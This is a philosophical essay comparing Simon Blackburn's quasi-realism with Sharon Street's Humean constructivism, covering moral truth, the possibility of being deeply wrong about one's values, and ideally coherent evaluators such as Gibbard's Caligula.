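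In the 2004 lecture, Blackburn applies this to a case in which someone comes upon children pouring gasoline on a cat, intending to burn it. The philosopher Jean Hampton had presented a choice between saying that burning cats is objectively wrong and saying that some people judge it wrong because of their psychology and the society they grew up in. Blackburn accepts both. He feels horror partly because he grew up in a humane society with some sympathy for animals, and he thinks it is good that he did. He admits that this is partly self-congratulation. He compares it to a scientist inferring a fact from her instrument's reading and then explaining the reading by that same fact.

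The comparison is weaker than Blackburn suggests. The fact helps to cause the scientist's reading, just as Jupiter's moons, another of the lecture's examples, helped to cause Galileo's sighting of them. But Blackburn says in the same lecture that duties and obligations don't explain things in this way. Parents who do their duty may succeed because their children flourish when treated well, and the duty itself adds nothing to the explanation. So the wrongness of burning cats doesn't help to cause our horror, and Blackburn's approval of his upbringing has to rest on other moral judgments, such as that sympathy for animals is worth having. He thinks we should expect no further support, but the scientist also has a causal link between the fact and the reading.

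A ranking that rewards maturity and sensitivity may also seem snobbish. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that McDowell and some of his followers had become elitist, because they let people with the right training discount how things strike everyone else. Someone could make the same charge against Blackburn. His best defence is that a critic who uses his standards must point to something in the case that the other person can examine, such as the cat's pain, and must accept the same kind of criticism in return, though this doesn't guarantee that the critic will listen.

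One part of coherence, treating like cases alike, seems less open to dispute. If a sensibility is a function, it can't return approval for one act and disapproval for another that fits exactly the same description. Blackburn argued in 1984 that people need this constraint because without it moral judgments would no longer track the features that matter to practical decisions. Wright (1985), in a review of the book, doubted this explanation. People may laugh at a joke once and not the second time without being accused of inconsistency, yet a good comedian can still plan an act. Moral responses could likewise guide action without the constraint, if they were predictable enough. This is a good objection to Blackburn's explanation of why the constraint seems to be part of the idea of moral judgment. His ranking needs only the more modest claim that we think worse of a judge who punishes one thief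 and pardons another for no reason.

### The best possible set of attitudes

In chapter 6 of *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn used the ranking to construct a notion of moral truth. Imagine that we take every possible opportunity to improve our attitudes. We learn more, imagine other lives more fully, remove inconsistencies, and go on until nothing remains to improve. Call the set of attitudes at this limit M*. If m is a moral commitment, then:

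m is true if and only if m belongs to M*.

Blackburn's support for a minimum wage, for example, is correct if it would survive all these improvements. An expressivist can therefore use the definition to distinguish "I approve of it" from "It is right", and to explain "I may be wrong about this" as the thought that some improvement would change one's mind.

Blackburn treated mistakes in arithmetic similarly in another work of 1984. A person who usually adds correctly sometimes slips. Hossein Khani reports that Blackburn explains why this is a slip, and not a sign that the person is following some other rule, by appealing to her dispositions to withdraw and replace answers. An answer accords with her dispositions if, for instance, she would give it and still stand by it after checking.

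Other philosophers had already defined right attitudes by reference to an ideal judge. David McNaughton's textbook *Moral Vision* describes a theory on which the right attitude is that of an ideal spectator, who is sympathetic and impartial. Defenders of the theory fix these traits in advance because they think them essential to a moral point of view. Blackburn leaves the standards for M* open to revision, since people who become more mature may also change their minds about what maturity is. The standards can therefore improve along with the attitudes. This makes his definition more flexible, but it also means that nobody can work out what belongs to M* without making moral judgments.

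People who start from different attitudes, or who make the same improvements in a different order, might end up with different sets of attitudes that they couldn't improve further. If one set includes approval of an act and another includes disapproval of it, the definition doesn't determine which attitude is correct.

Wright's review also discusses how good methods relate to truth. Blackburn thought we should generally accept conditionals such as "if all of a person's beliefs have a 'proper pedigree', then whatever she comes to believe is true". He also thought these conditionals should not be trivial, because good methods can lead people astray, and he complained that coherence theories of truth turn them into tautologies. His own definition of moral truth may do the same. If a "proper pedigree" requires every possible improvement, the moral version of the conditional is trivial, since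 M* consists of the attitudes that survive all those improvements. If it requires only the care that people actually manage, the conditional isn't trivial, because a later improvement could overturn the result. Wright suggested that moral truth might differ from ordinary factual truth here, and thought the idea worth pursuing, though Blackburn seemed unenthusiastic.

### Truth as an imagined point

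Blackburn later withdrew the definition, or at least the usual reading of it. Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* argues that quasi-realists must exempt themselves from the deepest kind of moral error. Blackburn replies in *Truth and A Priori Possibility* (2009) that he never offered M* as a reduction, meaning an account in other terms of what moral truth consists in. He now treats truth as an imagined point that guides inquiry. Asked when "Happiness is good" is true, he says only that happiness is good if and only if happiness is good.

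The claim that M* was never a reduction is partly convincing. The definition contains the word "best", so it couldn't have translated moral language into non-moral language. But it has the form of a definition, so readers could reasonably take it as an account of what it is for a moral claim to be true.

The later position fits better with the rest of Blackburn's theory. If someone asks why it is wrong to burn a cat, the definition allows the answer that disapproval of burning cats belongs to the best set of attitudes. Blackburn should find this answer as misguided as "because we disapprove of it", since it directs attention to the attitudes of imagined people and away from the cat. The later position leaves only the sentence about happiness, so anyone who wants to know whether happiness is good has to think about happiness.

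People who are unsure about a moral question can ask what further thought would change without supposing that there is a finished set of attitudes for them to discover. In work from 2006 that Hossein Khani discusses, Blackburn recommends a practical reading of moral uncertainty, in which someone who can't decide between two judgments keeps gathering evidence and trying to understand the situation better until one option outweighs the other. Blackburn also thinks it reasonable to be optimistic that "our best efforts can, in the end, close any issue", if people persist for long enough. This optimism is an attitude to inquiry and doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same answer.

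Wright prefers to keep a substantial notion of moral truth. *Truth in Ethics* proposes that truth may consist in different things for different subjects, just as identity does. A table may be the same one as yesterday because it has followed a continuous path through space and time, but nothing of that kind makes two numbers identical. Wright thinks "superassertibility" can serve as truth in subjects where truth can't lie beyond human recognition. Roughly, a claim is superassertible if there is a case for it that would hold up however closely we examined it and however much more we learned.

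This resembles membership of M*, but Wright does not combine it with expressivism. Moral opinions already have to survive appraisal by refined and complicated standards. Wright thinks that the more demanding these standards are, the less reason we have to say that moral talk merely expresses attitudes, rather than that moral truth is somehow constructed from the standards. Blackburn's ranking provides such standards, so Wright's challenge applies to it. Blackburn has to answer that the standards express attitudes too, and that people can use them without the standards amounting to a property called truth.

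### The comparison with probability

Blackburn supports this answer by comparing moral claims with claims about the probability of a single event. A surgeon says that a patient has a 70 percent chance of surviving an operation. Whether the patient lives or dies, the outcome doesn't show that 70 percent was the right figure. The surgeon might appeal to the survival rate among similar patients, but the patient belongs to more than one group, and their rates may differ. Perhaps 80 percent of patients of this age survive, but only 60 percent of patients with this heart condition do.

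Blackburn follows the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who thought that people who call something probable are expressing a degree of confidence. On this view, when a surgeon says that a patient's chance is 70 percent, we don't find a fact about the patient that makes this true. We can say only that the chance is 70 percent if and only if it is 70 percent. But a surgeon who has read the patient's records and knows how earlier operations went still gives a better estimate than one who guesses. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that people can base their estimates on more and more solid grounds, and that they begin to talk of knowledge when they give up on the chance of improving those estimates.

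If estimates of probability can be better or worse without a truth-condition of the kind philosophers look for, then the lack of one doesn't show that moral attitudes can't be. That is a real gain for Blackburn. But the comparison also reveals a difference, because people can score estimates against what happens. Suppose that two forecasters predict the weather for ten days, and it rains on seven of them. One says each day that the chance of rain is 0.7, and the other says 0.5. A common method takes the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and averages the results, so that a lower score is better:

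- For the first forecaster, (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.
- For the second forecaster, (7 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25.

The first forecaster did better, although no single day's weather showed that 0.7 was correct. We have no similar record for judging moral sensibilities. We could measure how much suffering each one leads to, but we would first have to make the moral judgment that suffering counts against a sensibility.

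Blackburn could reply that forecasters' scores don't by themselves show which forecaster to trust either. The scores cover only past cases, and someone who trusts the first forecaster about tomorrow is approving of a way of forming expectations that nobody can prove correct from neutral premises. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that probability rests only on facts. Even so, two forecasters with opposite habits will both see whether it rains, while two people with opposite moral attitudes may agree about every outcome and still disagree about which of them did better.

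### Ranking Marta and Ines

Marta ignores foreigners because she falsely believes that they suffer much less than her neighbors do. Her sensibility, which takes in beliefs and produces attitudes, may be good even though this belief is false. If she knew the truth, she would respond with concern, so we rank her present attitude below the one she would have with more information. If she formed the belief by avoiding news from abroad because it might cost her money, we can criticize this habit as well as the belief.

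Street also finds Marta mistaken, but by the standard of Marta's own concern about suffering. If contempt for foreigners were more fundamental to Marta's standpoint than that concern, Street could reach the opposite verdict. On Blackburn's account, Marta's critics would have no reason to change their verdict and would probably think worse of her.

Ines is harder to criticize, because her values are consistent and she knows how much people suffer abroad. She may even imagine their suffering in detail and feel nothing. The English philosopher R. M. Hare thought that consistency could still provide grounds for criticizing her. He would ask Ines to imagine being a foreigner who needs help and wants a donation, and to give that preference the same weight as her own. But *Moral Vision* argues that consistency alone doesn't require people to give up a judgment because they would prefer otherwise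 in someone else's position. Hare also needs the premise that moral convictions start out as mere preferences with no special authority. Ines can say that people ought to help their compatriots, and that if she were a foreigner, the responsibility to help her would fall to her compatriots there.

The remaining complaint is that Ines lacks sympathy for people who need it. Blackburn lets us make this complaint and call it true. We can support it by pointing out that pain hurts as much abroad as at home, and that nobody chooses where to be born, but Ines can accept both facts and remain unmoved. The ranking therefore gives us no independent proof that she ought to donate. It identifies her indifference, rather than her knowledge or logic, as what we think is wrong with her.

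Suppose a friend of Ines admires her loyalty, regards concern for distant strangers as sentimental, and so ranks Ines's sensibility above ours. On Blackburn's theory, we and the friend express opposing attitudes, so each of us will call the other's claim false. The theory doesn't imply that we are each right by our own standards, because neither side is reporting its standards. Blackburn likewise treats "It would be wrong to ignore them even if everyone approved" as a further moral verdict.

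On Street's theory, neither our standards nor the friend's matter, and "Ines has a reason to donate abroad" is false whoever says it. Unlike Street's test, which makes claims about Ines's reasons true or false, Blackburn's ranking doesn't make anything true. When we rank her sensibility below ours and say it is true that she ought to donate, we are giving our verdict on her, and the word "true" adds nothing substantial to it. If someone asks what makes the verdict true, Blackburn can point only to considerations such as the suffering of people abroad, which Ines already knows about.

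## Whether someone can be wrong about their deepest values

If Ines can know all the facts, reason well and still be wrong to ignore foreigners, her critics could be wrong in the same way. Like her, they have checked their facts and found their values consistent. A theory that lets us call her mistaken should therefore also let us doubt our own deepest values.

### Egan's argument

Beddor gives the example in *Fallibility for Expressivists* of Ava, who has just finished a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong. She is confident of her thesis, but she says she might be mistaken because she knows ethics is hard and many smart people disagree with her. A realist can easily explain this as the thought that her belief may not match the moral facts. Expressivists think her belief is more like a desire, and desires don't seem open to error. Bex-Priestley (2018) points out in *Error and the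 Limits of Quasi-Realism* that someone who wants the cat to be on the mat when it isn't is disappointed but hasn't made a mistake.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn bases his explanation on his standards for ranking sensibilities. He knows that people who fall short of these standards form bad opinions, and thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. On this account, when Ava says she might be mistaken, she is worrying that she would change her mind if she knew more, imagined more, or thought more coherently.

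Egan accepts that this explains many ordinary doubts. His objection is about beliefs that improvement would never remove. He calls a belief stable if it would survive every change that the believer would see as being for the better. The argument then runs as follows, in the words of a quasi-realist thinking about herself:

1. A moral belief of mine is mistaken only if some improving change would lead me to abandon it.
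2. If my belief is stable, no improving change would lead me to abandon it.
3. So my stable moral beliefs are never mistaken, and I can know this in advance, without examining any of them.
4. Other people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
5. There is no kind of moral error that others can make but that I can know in advance I will never make.

The last three claims can't all be true. The quasi-realist accepts the fourth because she need not share other people's standards. A torturer may have a belief that survives everything he would call an improvement, and she can still say it is false. Egan thinks the fifth claim is an important part of ordinary moral thought, and that quasi-realists have to give it up even though they promised to leave such thought alone. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, adds that anyone else who accepts quasi-realism can infer the same guarantee.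 If Ava and a meat-eating friend are both quasi-realists, each can conclude that her own stable belief is true, even if the two beliefs are contradictory.

Egan's definition leaves open what to say when improvements come in a series, as they usually do, and the person's standards change along the way. Suppose Clara believes it would be wrong to cut off her family. She joins a commune whose members teach her first to meditate, then to ignore criticism from outsiders, and finally to see family ties as a weakness. Each step feels like enlightenment when she takes it, and by the end she thinks she ought to cut her family off. The last step would have horrified her before she joined.

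Ridge distinguishes three tests for whether such a series counts. We could ask whether Clara would endorse every step now, by her present standards, whether she would endorse them all at the end, or whether she would endorse each step when she took it. Her original belief survives this series only on the first test, because she would now reject the later steps. Ridge thinks Egan needs the third test, because only a belief that is stable in that sense leaves the believer no rational way to abandon it.

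### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn's answer, in his 2009 paper, is that Egan uses "improving change" in two senses. In the first premise it has to mean a change that really is an improvement. In the second it means a change that the believer would regard as one, since that is how Egan defined stability. Blackburn separates two claims that someone might make about her own beliefs:

- (M) If nothing that I could recognize as an improvement would undermine my belief, it is true.
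- (I) If nothing that is an improvement would undermine my belief, it is true.

He accepts (I) and rejects (M). He thinks (I) is safe because a false belief can always be improved by replacing it with the truth. But Egan's conclusion needs (M), which an expressivist has no reason to accept.

Viktor, a dogmatist, shows what is wrong with (M). He believes that children owe their fathers absolute obedience, and he regards any doubt about this as weakness. He would call a change an improvement only if it made him firmer. His belief is therefore as stable as a belief can be, but he would be better for listening to his daughter, and if he did, he might give it up. People can also go wrong in the other direction. Clara lost a true belief through changes she took for improvements, and her new belief may now be as stable as Viktor's. So a belief may be true even if it would not survive apparent improvements.

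Blackburn does not reduce moral truth or moral error to anything else. He explains only what people are doing when they worry that they are wrong. Whether a moral belief is mistaken is itself a moral question, and "It is unstable" would usually be a bad answer.

Quasi-realists are clearly entitled to distinguish real from apparent improvements when they talk about someone else. "Clara thinks she has improved" describes Clara's attitude, while "Clara has improved" expresses the speaker's. They can also apply the distinction to their own past and future selves. If Ava learned that a drug would make her cruel but leave her feeling wiser, she could say now that she would be wrong then. Ridge makes this point about imagined versions of ourselves, whom we judge by our actual standards.

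Ava has more trouble applying the distinction to her current standards. She can't point to a change and say, "That would be an improvement, though I don't regard it as one." Realists can't say this either, but they can explain how there might be such a change without their knowing, because on their view the moral facts don't depend on anyone's standards. Ridge agrees that Egan slips between the two senses, and that it would beg the question to assume that they are equivalent in the first person. But quasi-realists set out to earn the right to talk like realists, so he thinks they can't just complain that their critics beg the question.

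Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn hadn't earned this right, because he never identified the state of mind that "My belief is stable, but it might be mistaken" expresses. When Ava says this about Viktor's belief, she thinks that no change he would count as an improvement would make him give it up, but that some change she would count as an improvement might. When she says it about her own belief, she is the judge of improvement in both cases, so she would have to believe both that her belief will survive every change she counts as an improvement and that it might not survive one of them.

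Blackburn can answer part of this. Suppose that Viktor does value evidence and fairness, but is too proud to notice when his daughter has a point. Then some change in his outlook would be an improvement by his own standards, though he would never recognize it as one. Ava can suspect that she is like this, and we can explain her suspicion without moral facts. But Egan's objection returns if we change the definition of stability. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) counts one outlook as better than another by a person's lights if this follows from that person's standards and the non-moral facts, whether or not the person would notice. If Ava's belief would survive every series of improvements in this sense, pride can't be keeping her from the truth. So Blackburn's distinction explains how someone can fear being obtuse, but not yet how they can fear that their standards would never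 lead them to a better outlook.

### Can a quasi-realist express the deeper doubt?

Ridge tries to make room for the deeper doubt by distinguishing what would happen from what could happen. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he also accepts that he might drop it and it might not fall, because he isn't completely certain that no fairy will hold it up. His confidence is about situations close to the actual one, while his doubt is about every situation he hasn't entirely excluded. Ava can likewise believe that her view of meat would survive every improvement and still accept that it might not.

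If she were certain that it would survive, she could no longer allow that she might be wrong. Ridge replies that such certainty would be her own fault, not a defect of expressivism. He is very confident, for example, that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he thinks it would be arrogant to give no credence to nihilism, the view that nothing is really good.

Gamester finds a gap in the argument about the pen. It makes sense to say "The pen would fall, but it could fail to fall," but not "It could be that the pen both falls and doesn't fall." For Ava to be deeply wrong, her belief has to be stable and mistaken in the same situation. Ridge has explained only how she can think her belief is stable while allowing for another situation in which it isn't.

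Bex-Priestley reaches the same conclusion without supposing that Ava is certain of anything. Ava only has to consider the possibility that one of her beliefs is stable. If "mistaken" implies that the belief might not survive the changes she approves of, she can't coherently describe a belief of hers as both stable and mistaken. She therefore has to accept that, necessarily, if a belief of hers is stable, it is true. No realist would accept this, so Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realism, as Blackburn first described it, fails.

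Beddor rejects the assumption behind all these arguments, that doubting a moral belief means wondering whether it would survive improvement. He objects that Blackburn's defense of (I) makes the account circular, since it explains "I might be wrong" in terms of improvement and then counts the removal of moral error as an improvement. He also objects, following Schroeder, that the account gives "might" an odd meaning. Expressivists deny that "It is not wrong to eat meat" means "I would not disapprove of eating meat if I were an ideal agent," and it is hard to see why adding "might" to both sentences would make them equivalent.

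Beddor proposes instead that "I might be mistaken" expresses incomplete confidence, whether the subject is morality or the weather. Suppose Ava is 80 percent confident that eating meat is wrong, and 95 percent confident assuming that her belief would survive every improvement. The remaining 5 percent is her confidence, under that assumption, that she is deeply wrong. She can coherently have this doubt about her own stable beliefs and about anyone else's, so Egan's asymmetry disappears.

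For this to work, expressivists must explain what it is to be 95 percent confident of a moral claim. They can't identify confidence with strength of disapproval, because, as Michael Smith pointed out, someone may be almost sure that an act is slightly wrong, or half sure that it is very wrong. Beddor builds on a proposal by Andrew Sepielli that uses two attitudes. In a simplified version, to be almost sure that eating meat is slightly wrong is to strongly approve of mild blame for people who eat it, and to be half sure that it is very wrong is to moderately approve of severe blame. It is unclear whether degrees of approval would obey the laws of probability, as degrees of confidence should. But quasi-realists need some account of moral confidence anyway, because people often say they are surer of one moral claim than another. Beddor's reply seems the best of these, because it gives Ava's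 doubt the same form as her other doubts and doesn't turn it into a prediction about what she would come to think.

### Is the asymmetry really smug?

Other philosophers accept the asymmetry but deny that it matters. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that people may reasonably keep their own view when they disagree with someone equally well placed to judge, so a quasi-realist who does so is not being smug. But as Gamester replies, even if Ava may reasonably keep her view, she should still be able to allow that the other person could be right. Horgan and Timmons also say that the doubt Egan describes belongs to metaethics and not to ordinary moral thought, so quasi-realists need not make room for it. Gamester makes the related suggestion that an expressivist can admit that expressivism might be false, and that if there are independent moral facts, even her stable beliefs might not match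 them. But she can then imagine being deeply wrong only by imagining that her theory of morality is wrong too.

Bex-Priestley accepts the asymmetry and argues that it is harmless. He still thinks that any one of his moral beliefs might be false. But he can't coherently think that he holds a false one that he could never correct in a way he would see as an improvement. He can't rule this out in advance for other people, but he can learn from meeting them that they are open to correction too. He has never met anyone he thought was beyond it. He also points out that ordinary people don't think about what they can know in advance.

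A quasi-realist could also avoid the asymmetry by supposing that everyone's inquiries would eventually reach the same conclusions, or by making moral truth relative to the conclusions each person's inquiry would reach. Bex-Priestley rejects both because he thinks a torturer could be settled in his view and still be wrong.

Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If Viktor's outlook is less informed and less imaginative than Ava's, she has a reason beyond its not being her own to think that he can make errors that she can't. But suppose Ava's friend is better informed, Ava is more coherent, and Ava's standards don't settle how to weigh information against coherence. If their inquiries would lead them to opposite conclusions about meat, it would be arbitrary for Ava to say that only the friend could be deeply wrong. Gamester proposes that such cases have no determinate answer, because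 a moral belief is determinately correct only if inquiry from every reasonable outlook would favor it.

One objection is that questions about abortion, euthanasia and much else might have no determinate answer. Gamester replies that most such disagreements probably depend on some lack of information, sensitivity or coherence that further thought could repair. His proposal deals well with disagreements between equals but less well with someone whose whole outlook is bad, because on his account Ava's own inquiry determines which outlooks count as reasonable. If it would lead her to count only fellow fanatics as reasonable, their agreement would be no check on her.

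### The limits of error on Street's theory

Street explains error without appealing to what people would think after improvement. On her theory, people's reasons follow from their values and the facts, and people often get their reasons wrong. But in a passage that Greif quotes, Street says of a person that "any mistakes she makes will, in the end, be on her own terms".

This allows for a good deal of error. A woman who cares above all about fairness might find that dozens of her habits and loyalties conflict with it. People can also misjudge how deep their values go. A man might think his career matters most to him until his daughter falls ill. Whether someone can be wrong to hold the value that really is deepest depends on how we understand Street's rule that deeper values prevail. If the deepest value always prevails, nothing else in the person's standpoint can defeat it. But if several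 weaker values can together outweigh a stronger one, a man whose deepest value is family honor could be wrong to hold it, because his love for his daughter, his sense of fairness and his dislike of violence could together outweigh it.

A whole standpoint can't be wrong in this way, because no other values are left to test it against. The same is true of a creature that values only its own death, whose single value Street considers neither correct nor incorrect. The theory therefore implies that, once we have tested someone's deepest values against everything else they value, there is no further question about whether those values are right. It doesn't imply that they are right. Korsgaard, whose constructivism is not Humean, can still say that her Mafioso is wrong in his deepest values, even if they fit together perfectly.

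Street has as little basis for judging Clara's change of standpoint as for judging the former Klansman's. If no trace of Clara's old values remains, her reasons follow from her new ones. Each standpoint is wrong by the other's standards, but neither has authority over the other. Street can't say, as Blackburn can, that Clara has lost a true belief about what she now has reason to do and gained a false one.

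The theory leaves even less room for error if, as Greif argued about Alex the smoker, Street can't distinguish a misjudged value from a changed one. Only mistakes caused by ignorance of the facts would then remain. In a footnote, Greif also asks whether an act can be a mistake relative to a value that is neither correct nor incorrect. It seems that it can, since a driver can take a wrong turn whether or not her destination is worth reaching. But a poisoner who gets the dose wrong makes the same kind of mistake, and that isn't what people usually fear when they ask whether they are wrong about what matters most.

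Street can reply that her critics are asking for a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone values, and that antirealists deny we have such a standard. She can also question whether we should want one. Bex-Priestley makes a related point in defense of expressivism. He doubts that he could go on making moral judgments as before if he seriously thought that a perfectly consistent torturer was as likely to be right as he was. A theory that allows errors that no amount of reflection could reveal has to explain why we should trust reflection at all.

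This is a good reply to someone who wants a guarantee, but many people worry about their deepest values for a more modest reason. They know that some slaveholders were educated and thoughtful, and they wonder whether their own descendants will judge them as we judge those slaveholders. Street can say that most slaveholders relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, or ignored values they held elsewhere in their lives. But if a slaveholder made no such mistake, her theory implies that he wasn't wrong about his reasons, and so his case gives us no cause to fear that we are wrong about ours.

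### Who can be wrong, and who can say so

On Street's view, therefore, neither Ines nor her critics can be wrong in their whole standpoint, so nobody can correctly say that they are. Egan's charge of smugness doesn't apply to this view, because everyone is equally immune to this kind of error.

On Blackburn's theory, Ines can be deeply wrong, and anyone whose standards condemn her indifference can say so. She can say the same about them. Ava can also say it about her past self or a possible future self. She can express only a partial doubt about her present self, and that depends on whether Beddor or someone else can explain moral confidence in terms that an expressivist can accept. If she is deeply wrong now, someone else will have to say how, and no change that Ava would count as an improvement will lead her to agree.

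## What each theory can say against a coherent evaluator with alien values

Ava can only suspect that her deepest values are wrong. For a clearer test, philosophers invent people whose values seem plainly wrong to us and stipulate that these people make no other mistake. Street calls them "ideally coherent eccentrics".

Allan Gibbard introduced the best-known coherent evaluator with alien values, the ideally coherent Caligula, in an essay on Korsgaard's lectures. This Caligula values other people's torment above all else. He seems to be a counterexample to Korsgaard's claim that coherent agents must value humanity, since he values it only as something to hurt.

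Another example comes from Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who defended objective reasons. He describes a man who cares about pleasure and pain much as the rest of us do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be real and that he will feel it. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, although he has no false beliefs and doesn't contradict himself.

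Street's other eccentrics include people who, like Ann, care most about counting blades of grass, and people who care most about clasping their hands. They seem to waste only their own lives, while Caligula ruins other people's, so a theory could be convincing about them but not about him.

### From cruel people to coherent ones

Street thinks that nearly all real people who resemble these characters are confused or misinformed. Ancient writers report that the historical Caligula adored his sister Drusilla and feared assassination, which is how he died. Concerns like these could count against terrorizing the people around him. Other torturers falsely believe that their victims deserve to suffer. Like Marta, such people may be wrong by their own standards.

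Parfit's man also has real-life counterparts. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. When warned that he could end up in a wheelchair, he says he couldn't care less. If that were the whole truth, Street's theory would imply that he has no present reason to be careful. But Shemmer thinks people often fail to recognize what they care about. If the hiker hopes to climb again next summer, he already has a reason to use a rope.

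Gibbard's Caligula differs from the historical one in having no concerns that cruelty might frustrate. He doesn't torture out of anger or to feel powerful, because neither matters to him in itself. He will spare a victim today if this gives him access to a hundred later, and he will die if his death would produce enough misery. He works as tirelessly as an aid worker, but to cause suffering. Street suggests that when we are sure he is making a mistake, we may still be picturing an ordinary cruel man, who probably is making one.

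This explains some of our confidence that Caligula is wrong, but probably not all of it. Someone can keep every detail of the reversed aid worker in mind and still think that his victims' screams give him a reason to stop. The details show that he is unlike us, but he could still be mistaken.

### Three ways to be indifferent to Tuesdays

Street applies the same method to Parfit's man, who is hard to describe. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) sets out two readings that Street distinguishes, then adds a third.

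On Street's first reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to schedule an agonizing operation for Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes he hates the agony and tries to cancel the operation. His Monday self therefore has to plan ahead to stop his Tuesday self from cancelling, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. We may object to what he does on Monday, but perhaps for the same reason that we object to hurting someone else.

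Some philosophers would say the Monday self is ignoring a reason of his own. David Sobel, who also grounds reasons in what people care about, proposes that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it. The man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid agony, so he has one on Monday too. Shemmer, who lists Street among those who count only present concerns, finds this argument circular. Sobel says the principle serves the agent's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns count now, which is the question at issue. The principle also has odd results. If you knew that you would one day care only about money, you would have reason to start working toward your future self's fortune, even if that life didn't appeal to you now. Shemmer himself thinks future reasons sometimes count in the present, depending on how stable we have reason to keep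 our attitudes.

On Street's second reading, the man is just as indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street calls this version Indy and imagines that some peculiar course of evolution made him become detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it seems sensible for him to choose the Tuesday operation.

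Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. He has an ordinary preference for having his pains when they won't make him suffer. Chappell's third reading describes a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesday under that description. If someone convinced this man on a Tuesday that it was Wednesday, his pain would be as bad as on any other day.

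To separate this man from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine will produce intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday.
- On Wednesday, the machine will produce moderate suffering.

If Indy picks Wednesday, he is sane, but then he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as it first appeared.

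Chappell is right that the example of Indy doesn't address the original case. Street can still reply that we find the third man nearly impossible to imagine, since he would need a view about which time zone counts and might pay to have his surgery moved across the International Date Line. But once we fill in these details, her theory still implies that he has most reason to choose the worse suffering, provided that his other values don't count against it. She has to accept that result because she can no longer avoid it by redescribing him.

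### Five criticisms

Someone who says there is something wrong with Caligula might mean any of several things. They might mean that he has the facts wrong, for example because he thinks his victims enjoy the pain, or that he fails by his own standards, as he would if he tortured the sister he loved. They might also mean that he ignores a reason he has to stop, or that his values are mistaken. Or they might mean that we should oppose him, which could be true even if he has made no mistake.

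The table applies both theories to the coherent Caligula and takes words such as "true" and "reason" at face value.

| Criticism | Street | Blackburn |
|---|---|---|
| He has the facts wrong | False by stipulation | False by stipulation |
| He fails by his own standards | False by stipulation | False by stipulation |
| He has a reason to stop | False, whoever says it | We may say so and call it true |
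| His values are mistaken | False of his values taken as a whole | We may say so and call it true |
| We should oppose him | True, because it follows from our values | We may say so and call it true |

The theories also differ about the last criticism, although both allow it. Suppose Caligula has an equally coherent admirer. On Street's theory, we have reason to oppose Caligula and the admirer does not. On Blackburn's, we can add that the admirer ought to oppose him too, and that failing to see this is a fault in the admirer.

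### What Street says about Caligula

Street accepts that the coherent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people. On her theory, this claim states only what follows from his values and the facts, so it doesn't express approval. Similarly, a chess commentator can say that a player has every reason to sacrifice her queen while hoping that she loses. If Caligula asked us how best to carry out the torture, there would be a correct answer, but we would have excellent reason to lie to him.

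The evaluator's reasons don't limit ours. Our values give weight to his victims, so we have reason to hide them, warn others and lock him up, whether or not he agrees that this is justified. We can also hate and fear him. Bernard Williams, whom Guardo classes with Street as a Humean constructivist, pointed out that we can call someone cruel or selfish without claiming that he has a reason to change.

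Blame is harder to justify, because blaming people usually implies that they had reason to act differently, and on Street's theory Caligula had none. A commenter on the blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (exapologist 2013) wonders whether such beings would be acting immorally or would be more like sharks or crocodiles with greater intelligence. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because Caligula, unlike a shark, can understand an accusation. But if Street is right, an accusation that he ignored a reason to stop would be false.

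According to the same commenter, one of Street's replies is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions about moral reasons, which may differ from what an agent has reason to do overall. Denying that Caligula has a moral reason to stop may sound absurd simply because we use the word "moral" for reasons of a certain kind, such as concern for others. In that sense, he might have a moral reason that has no bearing on what he ought to do, much as etiquette can require something of a person who has no reason to be polite.

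This reply makes it harder for Street to say that Caligula acts wrongly. If "Caligula acts wrongly" means that he has strong reason to stop, as Street assumes elsewhere, her theory implies that it is false. If "wrongly" means something else, we can call the claim true, but Street then needs another account of what makes it true. The commenter suspects that this account would have to make moral truths, unlike truths about reasons, independent of everyone's attitudes. It wouldn't have to, since "wrong" might refer to standards that most human beings share. But an account of reasons alone would no longer cover all of ethics.

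### Does Street concede too much?

Caligula illustrates one of two familiar complaints against constructivism. Yair Levy notes in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* that the theory seems to allow both too many reasons and too few. It implies that Caligula has a reason to torture, and it may imply that a passerby who could save a drowning child without any sacrifice has no reason to do so, if nothing in the passerby's standpoint supports it. The second complaint seems more troubling in practice, because indifference is more psychologically plausible than a single-minded love of torment.

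Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, makes a related objection to relativists who let a bystander's views settle the moral quality of an assault. Sepielli finds it bizarre that this should depend on what somebody in another time and place thinks, rather than on the attacker and the victim. Street avoids this form of the objection because, on her theory, bystanders' values don't affect what the attacker has reason to do. But her theory also implies that the victim's pain gives the attacker a reason only if the attacker's own standpoint gives weight to such pain, or to something that depends on it. Many people will find this just as strange, because the pain itself seems to be the reason.

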